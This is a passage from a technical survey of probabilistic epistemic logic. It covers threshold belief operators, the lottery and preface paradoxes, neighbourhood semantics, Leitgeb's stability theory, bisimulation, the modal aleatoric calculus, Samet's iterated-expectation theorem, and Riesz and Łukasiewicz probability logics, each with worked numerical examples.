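In an uncountable model, certainty can differ from truth at all accessible worlds. In Meier's example, the distribution is uniform over the numbers from 0 to 1, and the agent is certain of a sentence that is false at 1/2. No choice of accessible worlds removes the difference. If the distribution is uniform at every world, then for every number x the agent is certain that the actual number is not x. If certainty meant truth at all accessible worlds, no x could be accessible, so the agent would be certain of every sentence, including contradictions. Axioms K, D, 4 and 5 still hold in this model, because each involves only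 finitely many sentences.

### Below certainty

Suppose three horses have equal chances of winning a race, and the threshold is 0.6. The agent assigns probability 2/3 to horse 1 losing, which passes the threshold. It also assigns 2/3 to "if horse 1 loses, horse 2 wins", which is true exactly when horse 1 or horse 2 wins. But it assigns only 1/3 to horse 2 winning, so axiom K fails.

Van Eijck and Renne, whose operator requires a probability strictly above the threshold, show that K fails at every rational threshold c between 0 and 1. They give horse 2 a probability of c and divide the rest equally between the other two horses. Each premise then has probability (1+c)/2, which is more than c, but the conclusion has probability c, which does not pass the threshold.

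Their title comes from interpreting the threshold as betting odds. An agent that stakes p dollars on φ, and receives q dollars if φ is true, expects to gain q·P(φ) − p dollars. This is positive exactly when P(φ) is greater than p/q, so an agent believes φ at threshold p/q exactly when it expects to profit from the bet.

The table shows which laws survive, with "at least" as the test.

| Law | Certainty (r = 1) | Threshold above ½ and below 1 |
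|---|---|---|
| Necessitation: if φ is provable, so is B≥r φ | Holds | Holds |
| B≥1(φ→ψ) → (B≥r φ → B≥r ψ) | Holds | Holds |
| K: B≥r(φ→ψ) → (B≥r φ → B≥r ψ) | Holds | Fails |
| Conjunction: (B≥r φ ∧ B≥r ψ) → B≥r(φ∧ψ) | Holds | Fails |
| D: ¬(B≥r φ ∧ B≥r ¬φ) | Holds | Holds |
| T: B≥r φ → φ | Only with a condition on the model | Fails |
| 4 and 5 | Hold under introspection | Hold under introspection |

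Axiom D fails at r = ½, because an agent who believes a coin is fair gives both heads and tails a probability of at least ½. The axiom holds if the test is "more than ½" instead.

The best-known case against conjunction is Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox. Suppose a fair lottery has 100 tickets, exactly one of which wins, and set r = 0.99. Each ticket loses with probability 0.99, so the agent believes of each ticket that it will lose. The probability that tickets 1 and 2 both lose is 0.98, so even the conjunction of two of these beliefs is below the threshold. The conjunction of all 100 has probability zero. The agent is also certain that some ticket wins, which makes its beliefs jointly inconsistent.

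However, the agent never believes a contradiction, because contradictions have probability zero. In this respect the threshold operator improves on a cut-off for the weights of single worlds.

### The rule that replaces K

Although K fails, an agent can still draw conclusions from uncertain premises if it keeps track of the uncertainty. The rule is:

from B≥r(φ→ψ) and B≥s φ, infer B≥(r+s−1) ψ.

The rule holds because ψ can be false only where φ→ψ or φ is false. The first is false with probability at most 1−r and the second with probability at most 1−s, so ψ is false with probability at most (1−r) + (1−s) and true with probability at least r+s−1. If r+s is 1 or less, the rule gives no information.

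The bound cannot be improved in general. In the horse race, both premises have probability 2/3, so the rule guarantees that the conclusion has probability at least 2/3 + 2/3 − 1 = 1/3, and its actual probability is exactly 1/3.

The same reasoning gives B≥(r+s−1)(φ∧ψ) from B≥r φ and B≥s ψ. Ohlbach and Herzig use this rule for conjunctions in *Parameter Structures for Parametrized Modal Operators* and note that the product rs can replace r+s−1 when the sentences are independent. De Carvalho Ferreira and colleagues give an example where the two values differ only slightly. A robot has two packages, one containing a bomb, which it can defuse by dunking that package in a toilet. Each dunk has a 0.1 chance of clogging the toilet. Dunking both packages is sure to defuse the bomb, and by the rule the toilet stays clear with probability at least 0.9 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.8. De Carvalho Ferreira and colleagues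 put the probability at exactly 0.8, which just meets the robot's target, but it would be 0.81 if the two dunks were independent.

In longer arguments, the uncertainties of the premises can add up. Patrick Suppes proved in 1966 that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion, meaning 1 minus its probability, is at most the sum of the premises' uncertainties. Ernest Adams later tightened this bound for arguments with redundant premises. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the conclusion is p∧(q∨r), and the premises p, q and r have uncertainties of 1/11, 2/11 and 2/11. Adding these gives a bound of 5/11. But the conclusion follows from p together with either q or r, so Adams gives q and r half weight, which lowers the bound to 3/11.

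Adding uncertainties also gives a minimum size for an inconsistent set of beliefs. If n beliefs are jointly inconsistent, then at every world at least one is false, so their uncertainties add up to at least 1. Each uncertainty is at most 1−r, so n must be at least 1/(1−r). At a threshold of 0.99, any set of fewer than 100 beliefs is consistent.

### Neighbourhoods instead of accessible worlds

No accessibility relation can give the truth conditions of a threshold operator that violates conjunction, because if φ and ψ are each true at every accessible world, then φ∧ψ is too. Logicians therefore use neighbourhood semantics, which assigns each world w a collection N(w) of sets of worlds, called its neighbourhoods. The formula □φ is true at w if the set of worlds where φ is true belongs to N(w).

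For a threshold operator, N(w) contains the sets whose probability is at least r. In the horse race with r = 0.6, these are the three two-world sets and the set of all three worlds. Adding worlds to a neighbourhood produces another neighbourhood, so the agent believes whatever follows from a single belief. But the intersection of two neighbourhoods can have probability below r, so the agent can believe two propositions without believing their conjunction. Kripke models correspond to the special case in which N(w) consists of the set of accessible worlds and every set that includes it.

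Guallart compares neighbourhood models and probabilistic Kripke models for degrees of belief. His neighbourhood models have a nested series of collections of sets, one collection for each threshold, and a Dempster–Shafer belief function b(w,·), which assigns lower bounds on probabilities. He proves that every probabilistic Kripke model has an equivalent neighbourhood model in which b is additive, and that every neighbourhood model with an additive b has an equivalent probabilistic Kripke model. The function b is additive if its value for a union of non-overlapping sets is the sum of its values for those sets.

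A non-additive neighbourhood model has no equivalent among probabilistic Kripke models. Suppose b assigns 0.4 to {w2}, 0.3 to {w3} and 1 to {w2,w3}. This is compatible with every distribution that divides the whole weight between the two worlds and gives w2 between 0.4 and 0.7. Guallart's motivation is that people usually take "Ann believes that the probability of rain is at least 50 per cent" to mean that Ann has a lower bound in mind but no exact figure, a meaning that B≥0.5 rain cannot express in a probabilistic Kripke model.

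One of Guallart's lemmas, that the smallest sets with a positive value never overlap, is false for belief functions in general. A belief function can commit 0.5 to {w1,w2} and 0.5 to {w2,w3} without dividing either amount between the worlds, so the smallest sets with a positive value overlap at w2. The equivalence still holds, because an additive belief function on a finite set of worlds is a probability distribution, which gives the weight of each world directly.

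Ohlbach and Herzig used neighbourhoods for another reason. They wanted "in half of all cases, F holds in 60 per cent of the subcases" to imply that F holds in at least 30 per cent of all cases. An ordinary accessibility relation does not guarantee this, because the worlds accessible from a subcase need not be among the worlds counted at the start. Their neighbourhood function therefore takes a set of worlds as input instead of a single world. For degrees of belief, introspection already supports a stronger inference. If an agent gives positive probability to its degree of belief in F being at least q, then its degree of belief in F is at least q.

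Neighbourhoods also allow patterns of belief that no distribution can produce. Take seven worlds, numbered 1 to 7, and let a set be a neighbourhood if it contains one of

{1,2,4}, {2,3,5}, {3,4,6}, {4,5,7}, {1,5,6}, {2,6,7}, {1,3,7}.

Any two of these sets share a world, so the agent never believes both a sentence and its negation. But no distribution gives all seven sets a probability above ½. Each world lies in exactly three of the sets, so their probabilities always add up to 3, and seven probabilities above ½ would add up to more than 3.5. Building on work by Dana Scott and Wolfgang Lenzen, van Eijck and Renne state the extra conditions that a finite neighbourhood model must meet to come from a distribution when the threshold is "more than ½". They leave the problem open for other thresholds.

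### Is belief just high probability?

People who accept the truth clause for B≥r can still disagree about whether it captures what "believes" means. The Lockean thesis is the view that it is rational to believe a sentence exactly when one's degree of belief in it is high enough. Richard Foley gave it that name because he found hints of it in John Locke. Silva lists three challenges to the view in *The Lockean Thesis*: the lottery paradox, the preface paradox and merely statistical evidence.

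In David Makinson's preface paradox, an author has researched every claim in a book and believes each one, but admits in the preface that the book must contain a mistake. If the book makes 300 independent claims, each with probability 0.99, the probability of at least one mistake is about 0.95. With a threshold of 0.95, the author believes every claim and also believes that at least one of them is false.

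The problem of statistical evidence concerns single beliefs. Many philosophers hold that someone with a lottery ticket should not believe outright that it has lost merely because the odds are long, but may believe it after reading the result in a newspaper. Yet the chance of a misprint may be larger than the chance of winning. If so, any threshold low enough to allow the belief based on the newspaper also allows the belief based on the odds.

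One reply to the paradoxes is to accept that rational beliefs need not be closed under conjunction. Van Eijck and Renne set the philosophical dispute aside, but point out that there is nothing generally paradoxical about a conjunction being less probable than its parts. This is always the case when two sentences are independent and neither is certain or impossible. The betting interpretation makes this reply attractive, because it can be sensible to bet on each of 100 claims at given odds but refuse to bet at the same odds that all of them are true. The drawback is that an agent may not freely combine its beliefs as premises. This matters little in short arguments from very probable premises, because the conclusion's uncertainty is at most the sum of the premises' small uncertainties, but it matters a great deal in long arguments.

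Another reply is to raise the threshold to 1. Conjunction then holds, but hardly anyone would believe anything about the world. The patient whose test leaves a 0.001 chance that she is healthy would not believe that she is ill.

In Hannes Leitgeb's stability theory, belief is closed under conjunction even when the threshold is below 1. In a finite model, a set K of worlds is stable if each world in K is more probable than all the worlds outside K together. The agent believes the sentences that are true throughout K, so belief is an ordinary box with K as the set of accessible worlds. It is also a threshold operator, with r equal to the probability of K. A sentence true throughout K has at least that probability. A sentence false at some world v in K has a probability of at most 1 − μ(v), which is less than the probability of K because v is more probable than all the worlds outside K together.

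Flaminio, Godo and colleagues (2025), in *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change*, prove the converse for finite models in which every world has positive probability. If the beliefs above a threshold greater than ½ are closed under logical consequence, including conjunction, then they are exactly the sentences true in every world of some stable set. *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) describes Leitgeb's view as a refinement of the Lockean thesis, in which choosing a stable set amounts to choosing a threshold.

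Leitgeb calls the general idea the Humean thesis. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) explains that, on this thesis, an agent believes a sentence if and only if its probability stays above a threshold under every supposition compatible with everything the agent believes. A threshold of ½ shows the link with stable sets. Under the supposition that the actual world is either v, which is in K, or one of the worlds outside K, the probability of K is more than ½ exactly when v is more probable than all the worlds outside K combined.

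The theory gives the expected results for the two patients. For the first, the world where she is ill has probability 0.999 and is stable on its own, so she believes that she is ill. For the second, the two worlds have equal probability and only the set of both is stable, so she believes neither that she is ill nor that she is healthy.

In the 100-ticket lottery, every world has probability 0.01. If K leaves out even one world, no world in K is more probable than everything outside K, so only the set of all 100 worlds is stable. The agent does not believe of any ticket that it will lose, and the paradox disappears. Now suppose the agent cares only about ticket 1 and distinguishes two worlds, one where it loses, with probability 0.99, and one where it wins. The first is stable on its own, so the agent believes that ticket 1 will lose. The probability that ticket 1 loses is the same in both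 models, and only the division into worlds has changed. Leitgeb accepts this dependence as a form of sensitivity to context. Stability therefore does not solve the problem of statistical evidence, since in the two-world model the agent believes, on the basis of the odds alone, that its ticket will lose.

*Stability and Scepticism in the Modelling of Doxastic States* raises the objection that the theory may be too sceptical for real life. Flaminio and colleagues show that if K contains n worlds, the probability of K must be greater than n/(n+1), because each of those worlds is more probable than all the worlds outside K combined. An agent whose beliefs leave 99 possibilities open must therefore be more than 99 per cent sure that one of them is actual, and people often distinguish far more possibilities than that.

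*Belief Revision from Probability* (2023) rejects a version of the stability requirement which says, roughly, that learning something compatible with one's beliefs should not make one give any of them up. It also rejects the idea that rational beliefs should be stable in anything like Leitgeb's sense. Leitgeb's condition alone does not guarantee that this requirement is met, because, as *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* points out, stability at one time is not a complete rule for how beliefs change when the agent learns something.

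The case for stability therefore depends on how much one values closure under conjunction. Those who can do without it can use the threshold operator with the r+s−1 rule instead of stable sets. How high a threshold people use for "believes" is a separate, empirical question.

### When two models satisfy the same formulas

Two different models can satisfy exactly the same formulas. Suppose that during the machine test someone tosses a fair coin next to the machine, nobody sees the result, and the language has no sentence about it. Adding the coin to the model splits each of the four worlds into two, each with half the original weight, but no formula in the language distinguishes the new model from the old one.

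Kim Larsen and Arne Skou defined the relevant kind of equivalence in 1991, for systems that move from state to state at random. A probabilistic bisimulation groups the worlds of a model into classes that meet two conditions:

- worlds in the same class agree on every atomic sentence
- for each agent i and each class C, the probability μ_i(w,C) is the same for all worlds w in the same class.

Worlds in the same class then satisfy the same formulas, by induction on the structure of formulas. If φ has the same truth value throughout each class, the set of worlds where φ is true is a union of classes. φ therefore has the same probability at all worlds in a class, so B_i≥r φ has the same truth value at those worlds for every r.

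In the model with the coin, each class is a pair of worlds that differ only in the result of the toss. The earlier eight-world model, in which Alice may not have looked at the test result, does not shrink in this way. Its worlds also come in pairs that agree on every atomic sentence, but Alice's degree of belief in the fault differs within each pair.

Van Eijck and Schwarzentruber define bisimulation by comparing two models directly. A relation between their worlds is a bisimulation if any related worlds w and w′ agree on the atomic sentences and, for each agent and every set E of worlds accessible from w, there is a set E′ of worlds accessible from w′ that is at least as probable as E and contains only worlds related to some world in E. The same must hold with the two models exchanged. The condition is "at least as probable" rather than "equally probable" because one world may correspond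 to several. If w and u have weight ½ each and both correspond to a single world w′ of weight 1, the set {w} has no equally probable match in the second model.

They prove that bisimilar worlds satisfy the same formulas. The converse, an adaptation of a theorem by Matthew Hennessy and Robin Milner, holds if each agent has finitely many accessible worlds at every world. To prove it, suppose that w and w′ satisfy the same formulas but some set E, with probability α at w, has no match at w′. Then every set of probability α or more at w′ contains a world that differs from each world in E on some formula. There are finitely many such sets and finitely many worlds in E, so these formulas combine into a single formula φ that is true throughout E and false somewhere in each of those sets. So φ has probability at least α at w and less than α at w′. The weights in these models are rational, so α is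 too, and B≥α φ is true at w and false at w′, which contradicts the assumption.

The distinguishing formula contains only thresholds, so in these models the threshold language alone can distinguish any two worlds that are not bisimilar.

Leitgeb's stable sets are not invariant under this equivalence. If the only atomic sentence is "ticket 1 wins", the 100-world and two-world lottery models are bisimilar and satisfy the same threshold formulas. Yet the agent believes that ticket 1 will lose in the smaller model but not in the larger one. To add an operator for stable belief to the language, a logician must therefore either apply the definition of stability to classes of bisimilar worlds or include the agent's division of the possibilities in the model.

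## Letting a formula's value be an average over accessible worlds

In a many-valued probabilistic logic, a formula's value is a number, whereas a threshold formula is true or false, so nobody has to choose a threshold. The counterpart of the box averages a formula's value over the accessible worlds, weighted by their probabilities. In the machine test, the formula for Alice's expectation of a fault has the value 9/13 after a positive result and 1/37 after a negative one.

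The probability of a conjunction depends on more than the probabilities of its parts. In one toss of a fair coin, heads and tails each have probability ½, but "heads and heads" has probability ½ while "heads and tails" has probability 0. This is a problem for many-valued logics, which usually calculate the value of a compound formula from the values of its parts alone. The modal aleatoric calculus treats each occurrence of a sentence as a new toss, so multiplication is the right rule for "and". Riesz modal logic adds values and takes maxima and minima instead of combining events. Logics based on Łukasiewicz's many-valued logic keep ordinary true-or-false sentences inside a probability operator and allow intermediate values only outside it.

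### The modal aleatoric calculus

French and colleagues took the name of their calculus from *aleator*, Latin for a dice player. In its models, an atomic sentence x has a probability f_w(x) at each world w instead of a truth value. A formula has one of these forms:

- an atomic sentence x, or one of the constants ⊤ ("always") and ⊥ ("never")
- (α ? β : γ), which means "if α then β, else γ"
- (α | β)_i, which is agent i's expectation of α given β.

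Let P_w(α) be the value of α at w. Agent i's expectation of α at w is the weighted average

E_i(α) = Σ μ_i(w,u) · P_u(α), with the sum running over all worlds u.

The clauses for the values are:

- P_w(⊤) = 1, P_w(⊥) = 0 and P_w(x) = f_w(x)
- P_w(α ? β : γ) = P_w(α)·P_w(β) + (1 − P_w(α))·P_w(γ)
- P_w((α | β)_i) = E_i(α∧β) / E_i(β) if E_i(β) is greater than 0, and 1 otherwise.

The usual connectives are abbreviations:

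| Formula | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| ¬α | (α ? ⊥ : ⊤) | 1 − P(α) |
| α ∧ β | (α ? β : ⊥) | P(α)·P(β) |
| α ∨ β | (α ? ⊤ : β) | P(α) + P(β) − P(α)·P(β) |
| α → β | (α ? β : ⊤) | 1 − P(α) + P(α)·P(β) |

The expectation operator E_i α is short for (α | ⊤)_i, the expectation of α given something that always happens.

Each clause corresponds to a sampling procedure, and the value of a formula is the probability that the procedure returns "true". For (α ? β : γ), one samples α, then samples β if α returns true and γ otherwise. For (α | β)_i, agent i draws a world from its distribution and samples β there. If β returns true, the agent samples α at the same world and returns the result. Otherwise, the agent repeats the process with a new draw. When β has probability zero, the procedure never stops, and the formula has the value 1 by convention. Both (α | β)_i and (¬α | β)_i then have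 the value 1, much as every boxed sentence is vacuously true at a world with no accessible worlds.

### Every occurrence is a new toss

If x is the toss of a fair coin, x∧x means that two tosses both land heads, so x has the value ½ but x∧x has the value ¼. The law of excluded middle also fails. The value of x∨¬x is only ¾, because the first toss can make x false and the second can make ¬x false. In classical logic α∧(α→β) is equivalent to α∧β, but here, when α and β both have the value ½, the first formula has the value ⅜ and the second ¼. In *Reasoning about Chance*, which presents a later version of the logic without possible worlds, French notes that requiring x and x∧x to have equal values forces the value of x to be 0 or 1, since no other number equals its own square.

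An atomic sentence should therefore have an intermediate value only if it describes something that happens anew each time. Suppose someone tosses a coin and covers it, and the players bet on how it landed. If the model has a single world at which "heads" has the value ½, then (heads | heads)_i is also ½, as if a player who had seen the coin lying heads up still thought tails equally likely. The right model has two worlds, each of weight ½, with "heads" having the value 1 at one and 0 at the other. E_i heads is still ½, but (heads | heads)_i and E_i(heads ∨ ¬heads) are now both 1.

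The two-world model works because an agent draws one world for each expectation operator and evaluates everything inside the operator at that world. E_i(heads∧heads) requires one draw and has the value ½, while E_i heads ∧ E_i heads requires two and has the value ¼. *Aleatoric Predicates* (French 2024) obtains the same effect with marbles drawn from an urn. A variable refers to the same marble wherever it occurs, until the formula includes another draw. If half the marbles are red, the probability that one drawn marble "is red and is red" is ½, and the probability that two separate draws both produce red marbles is ¼.

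The die player of the first section faces both kinds of uncertainty. The number of sides is fixed but unknown, so it distinguishes the two worlds. Each roll is a new event, so "the roll is a 1", written p, is an atomic sentence with the value ¼ at one world and ⅙ at the other. E_a(p) is 5/24, as before, and the clauses give the expectation of a second 1 given a first without a separate step for shifting the weights:

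- E_a(p∧p) = ½ · 1/16 + ½ · 1/36 = 13/288
- (p | p)_a = (13/288) / (5/24) = 13/60

When α has positive probability, (α | α)_i is at least E_i α. The numerator of (α | α)_i is the average of the squares of α's values, which is at least the square of their average, and dividing both by E_i α gives the inequality. Equality holds only if α has the same value at every world with positive weight, in which case the agent learns nothing from observing α.

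The case study by French and colleagues uses a four-sided die in the game of pig, in which a player adds up rolls but loses the turn's total on a 1. The player thinks there is a 0.9 probability that the die is fair and a 0.1 probability that it rolls above 2 with probability 0.7. The chance of a 1 is 0.25 for the fair die and 0.15 for the biased one, and the chance of a 4 is 0.25 and 0.35. The expectation of a 1 given a 4 is

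(0.9 · 0.25 · 0.25 + 0.1 · 0.15 · 0.35) / (0.9 · 0.25 + 0.1 · 0.35) = 0.0615 / 0.26, or about 0.237.

The formula is about two rolls, not a single roll that is both a 1 and a 4. Rolling a 4 makes the biased die slightly more likely, which lowers the expectation of a 1 from 0.24.

### Ordinary modal logic inside the calculus

To show that the calculus generalises the logic K, French and colleagues translate each formula φ of ordinary modal logic into a formula φ* of the calculus. Atomic sentences stay as they are, "not" and "and" become the abbreviations in the table, and □_i φ becomes (⊥ | ¬φ*)_i, which one can read as "impossible given not-φ".

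A Kripke model can also be translated if each agent has at most countably many accessible worlds at any world. The translation keeps the worlds and gives each atomic sentence the value 1 where it is true and 0 where it is false. It can use any distributions for which μ_i(w,u) is positive exactly when u is accessible to i from w. If no world is accessible to i from w, it uses what French and colleagues call the empty distribution, which gives every world the weight 0.

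The claim is that φ* has the value 1 at the worlds where φ is true and 0 at all others. The proof works up from the parts of a formula:

1. For an atomic sentence, the claim holds by the choice of values.
2. If it holds for φ, it holds for ¬φ, because the value of ¬φ* is 1 minus the value of φ*.
3. If it holds for φ and ψ, it holds for φ∧ψ, because the product of two values that are 0 or 1 is 1 only when both are 1.
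4. Suppose that it holds for φ and that □_i φ is true at w. Then φ* has the value 1 at every accessible world, so ¬φ* has the value 0 at all of them and E_i(¬φ*) = 0. By the convention for conditions of probability zero, (⊥ | ¬φ*)_i has the value 1.
5. Suppose that it holds for φ and that □_i φ is false at w. Then φ is false at some accessible world v, where ¬φ* has the value 1. Since v has positive weight, E_i(¬φ*) is greater than 0. The numerator E_i(⊥∧¬φ*) is 0, so (⊥ | ¬φ*)_i has the value 0.

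The argument does not depend on the exact weights or on any condition on the accessibility relation, although French and colleagues require their Kripke models to be serial, transitive and Euclidean.

The embedding covers only models whose atomic sentences have the values 0 and 1. In other models, valid formulas of K can have lower values, as x∨¬x does for the fair coin. Even then, the translated box □_i α has the value 1 if α has the value 1 at every world with positive weight, and 0 otherwise. For the two patients with positive tests, "□ ill" has the value 0, but the expectation operator gives 0.999 for the first patient and 0.5 for the second.

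### Expecting another agent's expectation

Nesting the expectation operator gives a different quantity from nesting thresholds. In the machine test, Bob's probability that Alice thinks a fault at least as likely as not is 0.26, the probability of a positive result. His expectation of her degree of belief is

E_Bob(E_Alice fault) = 0.26 · 9/13 + 0.74 · 1/37 = 0.18 + 0.02 = 0.20.

The expectation gives less information about what Bob thinks Alice believes. In the eight-world version, where Bob thinks there is only a 50 per cent chance that she looked at the result, his probability that her degree of belief is at least ½ falls to 0.13. His expectation of her degree of belief stays at 0.20, because it is 0.20 in the cases where she did not look.

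Repeated sampling recovers the missing information. French and colleagues write a formula for "α comes out true at least a times in b samples". In the die example, the formula for at least one 1 in the next two rolls has the value 7/16 at the four-sided world and 11/36 at the six-sided world, so the player's expectation is 107/288, or about 0.37. For the formula "E_Alice fault comes out true at least n times in 2n samples", Bob's expectation is about 0.275 when n = 1. As n grows, the formula's value tends to 1 at the worlds where Alice's degree of belief is 9/13, since that is above one half, and to 0 where it is 1/37. Bob's expectation therefore tends to 0.26 in the original model and to 0.13 in the eight-world version.

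Bob's expectation of Alice's degree of belief equals his own degree of belief, 0.20, because they have a common prior p and Alice knows everything Bob knows. On each of her information cells C, Alice's degree of belief in the fault is p(fault ∧ C) / p(C). Bob's distribution is p, so he gives C the weight p(C). Multiplying the two gives p(fault ∧ C), and summing over her cells gives p(fault).

The equality fails if either assumption fails. After a positive result, Alice's expectation of Bob's degree of belief is 0.20, while her own is 9/13, because Bob lacks information she has. If Alice had started from a prior probability of 0.5 for the fault instead of 0.2, and Bob knew this, her degree of belief would be 0.9 after a positive result and 0.1 after a negative one. Bob's expectation of it would then be 0.26 · 0.9 + 0.74 · 0.1 = 0.308.

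#### Samet's theorem

When each agent has some private information, one agent's expectation of another's expectation need not equal anyone's own degree of belief. *Iterated Expectations and Common Priors* (Samet 1998) studies longer sequences of such expectations. In one sequence, Eve says what return she expects on a stock, Adam says what he expects her answer to be, Eve says what she expects Adam's answer to be, and so on. A second sequence starts with Adam.

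Samet's theorem applies to type spaces with finitely many worlds, in which every agent gives the actual world positive probability. He reduces the general case to one in which no smaller set of worlds is ever common knowledge. Under these conditions, every such sequence converges to a number that is the same at all worlds, so the limit is common knowledge. This holds for any number of agents, in any order, as long as each takes infinitely many turns. The agents have a common prior if and only if, for every quantity, all the sequences have the same limit. That limit is then the quantity's expectation under the common prior.

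The proof puts each agent's distributions in a matrix, with one row for each world. Multiplying the matrix by a column of values gives the agent's expectation at each world. Each multiplication replaces the values with averages of them, so the highest value cannot rise and the lowest cannot fall. Once the turns have linked all the worlds, the gap between the highest and lowest values shrinks by at least a fixed proportion in each block of turns, so the values converge to the same number at every world. A prior for agent i is a row of weights p that stays the same when multiplied by i's matrix. If p is a prior for every agent, no step changes the p-average of the values, so the limit is the p-average of the original quantity.

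The limits differ for the two players from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, who are certain of their own strategies but have no common prior. Player a's expectation of p∧q is ½ when a plays p and 0 otherwise. If b and a then take turns, the expectations converge to 4/23, or about 0.174. If b starts instead, b's expectation is ½ when b plays q and 0 otherwise, and the sequence converges to 9/46, or about 0.196.

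The theorem also implies Aumann's result about agreement. If it is common knowledge that agent a gives a sentence probability ½ and agent b gives it ⅓, every sequence that starts with a stays at ½ and every sequence that starts with b stays at ⅓, so the agents have no common prior. Two agents can also lack a common prior when they have no commonly known disagreement about that sentence, and then only the later terms of the sequences show that they lack one.

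Samet states that his results do not hold without the condition on the actual world, and that the general case needs common certainty in place of common knowledge. *Iterated expectations, compact spaces, and common priors* (Hellman, 2011) extends the characterisation to infinite sets of worlds that form a compact metric space, where the test uses the running averages of the iterated expectations.

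### Riesz modal logic

Computer scientists use similar logics to describe systems that move at random from state to state. Furber, Mardare and Mio (2020), in *Probabilistic logics based on Riesz spaces*, introduce one in which a formula's value can be any real number. A Riesz space is a vector space with an order in which any two elements have a maximum and a minimum, and the language has exactly the matching operations:

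- the constants 0 and 1
- rφ, which multiplies the value of φ by a real number r
- φ + ψ, which adds two values
- φ ⊔ ψ and φ ⊓ ψ, which take the larger and the smaller value
- ◇φ, whose value at a world is the expected value of φ at the next world.

The diamond here is an average, like E_i in the aleatoric calculus, and does not mean "possibly". The language has no atomic sentences. Instead, the weights at a world may add up to less than 1, and the missing weight is the probability that the system stops there. In an example with two states, the system at x₁ stays there with probability ⅓ and moves to x₂ with probability ½. From x₂ it moves to x₁ with probability ⅓. The value of ◇1 is the probability of making at least one more step, which is 5/6 at x₁ and ⅓ at x₂, and 1 − ◇1 is the probability of stopping at once. The value of ◇◇1 is the probability of making at least two more steps, which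 at x₁ is ⅓ · 5/6 + ½ · ⅓ = 4/9.

Two worlds give all of these formulas the same values exactly when the worlds are probabilistically bisimilar. Furber and colleagues assume that the worlds form a compact space and that the distributions vary continuously from world to world. Finite models satisfy both assumptions automatically.

Averaging preserves sums but not maxima. The value of ◇(φ+ψ) always equals that of ◇φ + ◇ψ, but Furber and colleagues show that ◇(φ⊔ψ) and ◇φ ⊔ ◇ψ can differ. If a fair coin has landed out of sight, the larger of the values of "heads" and "tails" is 1 at both worlds, so its average is 1. But each sentence has an average value of ½, so the larger average is ½. In ordinary modal logic, by contrast, "possibly φ or ψ" is equivalent to "possibly φ or possibly ψ".

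To apply the logic to degrees of belief, one can add atomic sentences with values 0 and 1 and a diamond for each agent. ◇_Bob ◇_Alice fault then has the value 0.20, as in the aleatoric calculus. Subtraction and maxima add something new. The absolute difference between two values is (φ−ψ) ⊔ (ψ−φ), so one can also write a formula for how far Bob expects Alice's degree of belief to be from his own:

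0.26 · (9/13 − 0.2) + 0.74 · (0.2 − 1/37) = 0.128 + 0.128 = 0.256.

Bob expects no change on average, but he expects a gap of about a quarter. In the eight-world model, where Alice may not have looked, the expected gap is half as large.

### Probability operators over Łukasiewicz logic

In 1995, Petr Hájek, Lluís Godo and Francesc Esteva instead kept ordinary two-valued sentences and added an operator Pr, where Pr(φ) means "φ is probable". The truth value of Pr(φ) is the probability of φ. For example, "the machine is faulty" is either true or false, and only "a fault is probable" is true to a degree. Since φ∧φ and φ are the same event, Pr(φ∧φ) always equals Pr(φ), so a hidden coin can be handled without special treatment.

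Outside the operator, formulas combine by Łukasiewicz's rules. Dubois, Godo and Prade (2023), in *An elementary belief function logic*, list the truth functions, where x and y are the values of the two parts:

| Connective | Value |
|---|---|
| Negation | 1 − x |
| Implication, → | min(1, 1 − x + y) |
| Strong conjunction, & | max(0, x + y − 1) |
| Strong disjunction, ⊕ | min(1, x + y) |
| Equivalence, ↔ | 1 minus the absolute difference of x and y |
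| Weak conjunction and disjunction | the smaller and the larger of x and y |

Strong conjunction is the r+s−1 rule for threshold operators in another form. That rule guarantees that Pr(ψ) is at least Pr(φ→ψ) + Pr(φ) − 1, which is the same as saying that

Pr(φ→ψ) → (Pr(φ) → Pr(ψ))

always has the value 1. Axiom K, which fails for thresholds below certainty, therefore holds for degrees of truth. In the three-horse race, Pr(φ→ψ) is ⅔, and Pr(φ) → Pr(ψ) is 1 − ⅔ + ⅓ = ⅔ as well.

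#### Adding accessibility

Ondrej Majer and Igor Sedlár combined this approach with accessibility relations in 2025. *Complexity of Łukasiewicz Modal Probabilistic Logics* (Kozhemiachenko and Sedlár, 2025) extends their language with multiplication, a form of division and the constant ½. The value of □φ at a world is the greatest lower bound of φ's values at the accessible worlds, and the value of ◇φ is the least upper bound.

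An agent can then be uncertain about a probability without assigning a probability to each possibility. In the bit-and-coin example, where the probability of heads depends on an unknown bit, □Pr(heads) has the value ½ and ◇Pr(heads) has the value ⅔. These are the agent's lower and upper probabilities of heads. The equivalence □Pr(heads) ↔ ◇Pr(heads) has a higher value the narrower the interval between them. Here the interval has width ⅙, so the value is 1 − ⅙ = 5/6.

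The same operators can describe actions. In an example from Kozhemiachenko and Sedlár, a robot fetches the right item from a warehouse with probability 0.8 if the light is on and 0.2 if it is off. The formula Pr(item) → □Pr(item), where □ stands for pressing the light switch, means that pressing the switch cannot lower the chance of success by much. Its value is 1 if the light is off and 1 − 0.8 + 0.2 = 0.4 if the light is on.

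With division, a formula can express a conditional probability, with value 1 when the condition has probability zero, as in the aleatoric calculus. Division also yields an operator △ that maps 1 to 1 and every lower value to 0. The threshold formula △(0.7 → Pr(φ)) then means "φ has probability at least 0.7". With multiplication, the formula △(Pr(φ∧ψ) ↔ Pr(φ)·Pr(ψ)) can express that φ and ψ are independent, which the linear inequalities of Fagin, Halpern and Megiddo cannot.

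*Reasoning About Probabilities, Actions, and Knowledge in Fuzzy Modal Logic* (Kozhemiachenko and Sedlár, 2026) gives each agent a probability operator and allows knowledge and action operators inside it. A formula can therefore compare two agents' probabilities directly. In the machine test, after a positive result, Alice's probability of a fault is 9/13 and Bob's is 0.2. The formula Pr_Alice(fault) → Pr_Bob(fault), which means that Alice does not think a fault much more likely than Bob does, has the value 1 − 9/13 + 0.2, or about 0.51. With △ in front, the value is 0, because Alice does think a fault more likely than Bob does.

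The order of the operators matters, because □Pr(φ) is a lower probability, whereas Pr(□φ) is the probability of knowing φ. Godo and colleagues showed in 2003 that the values of Pr(□φ) form a Dempster–Shafer belief function. In the version of the machine test where Bob knows only that 26 per cent of tests are positive, the inner measure of "fault or positive" was 0.26. This is also the probability that Alice, who sees the result, knows "fault or positive", since she knows it exactly when the result is positive. The probability that she knows there is a fault is 0, which matches the inner measure of "fault".

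### What the languages can express

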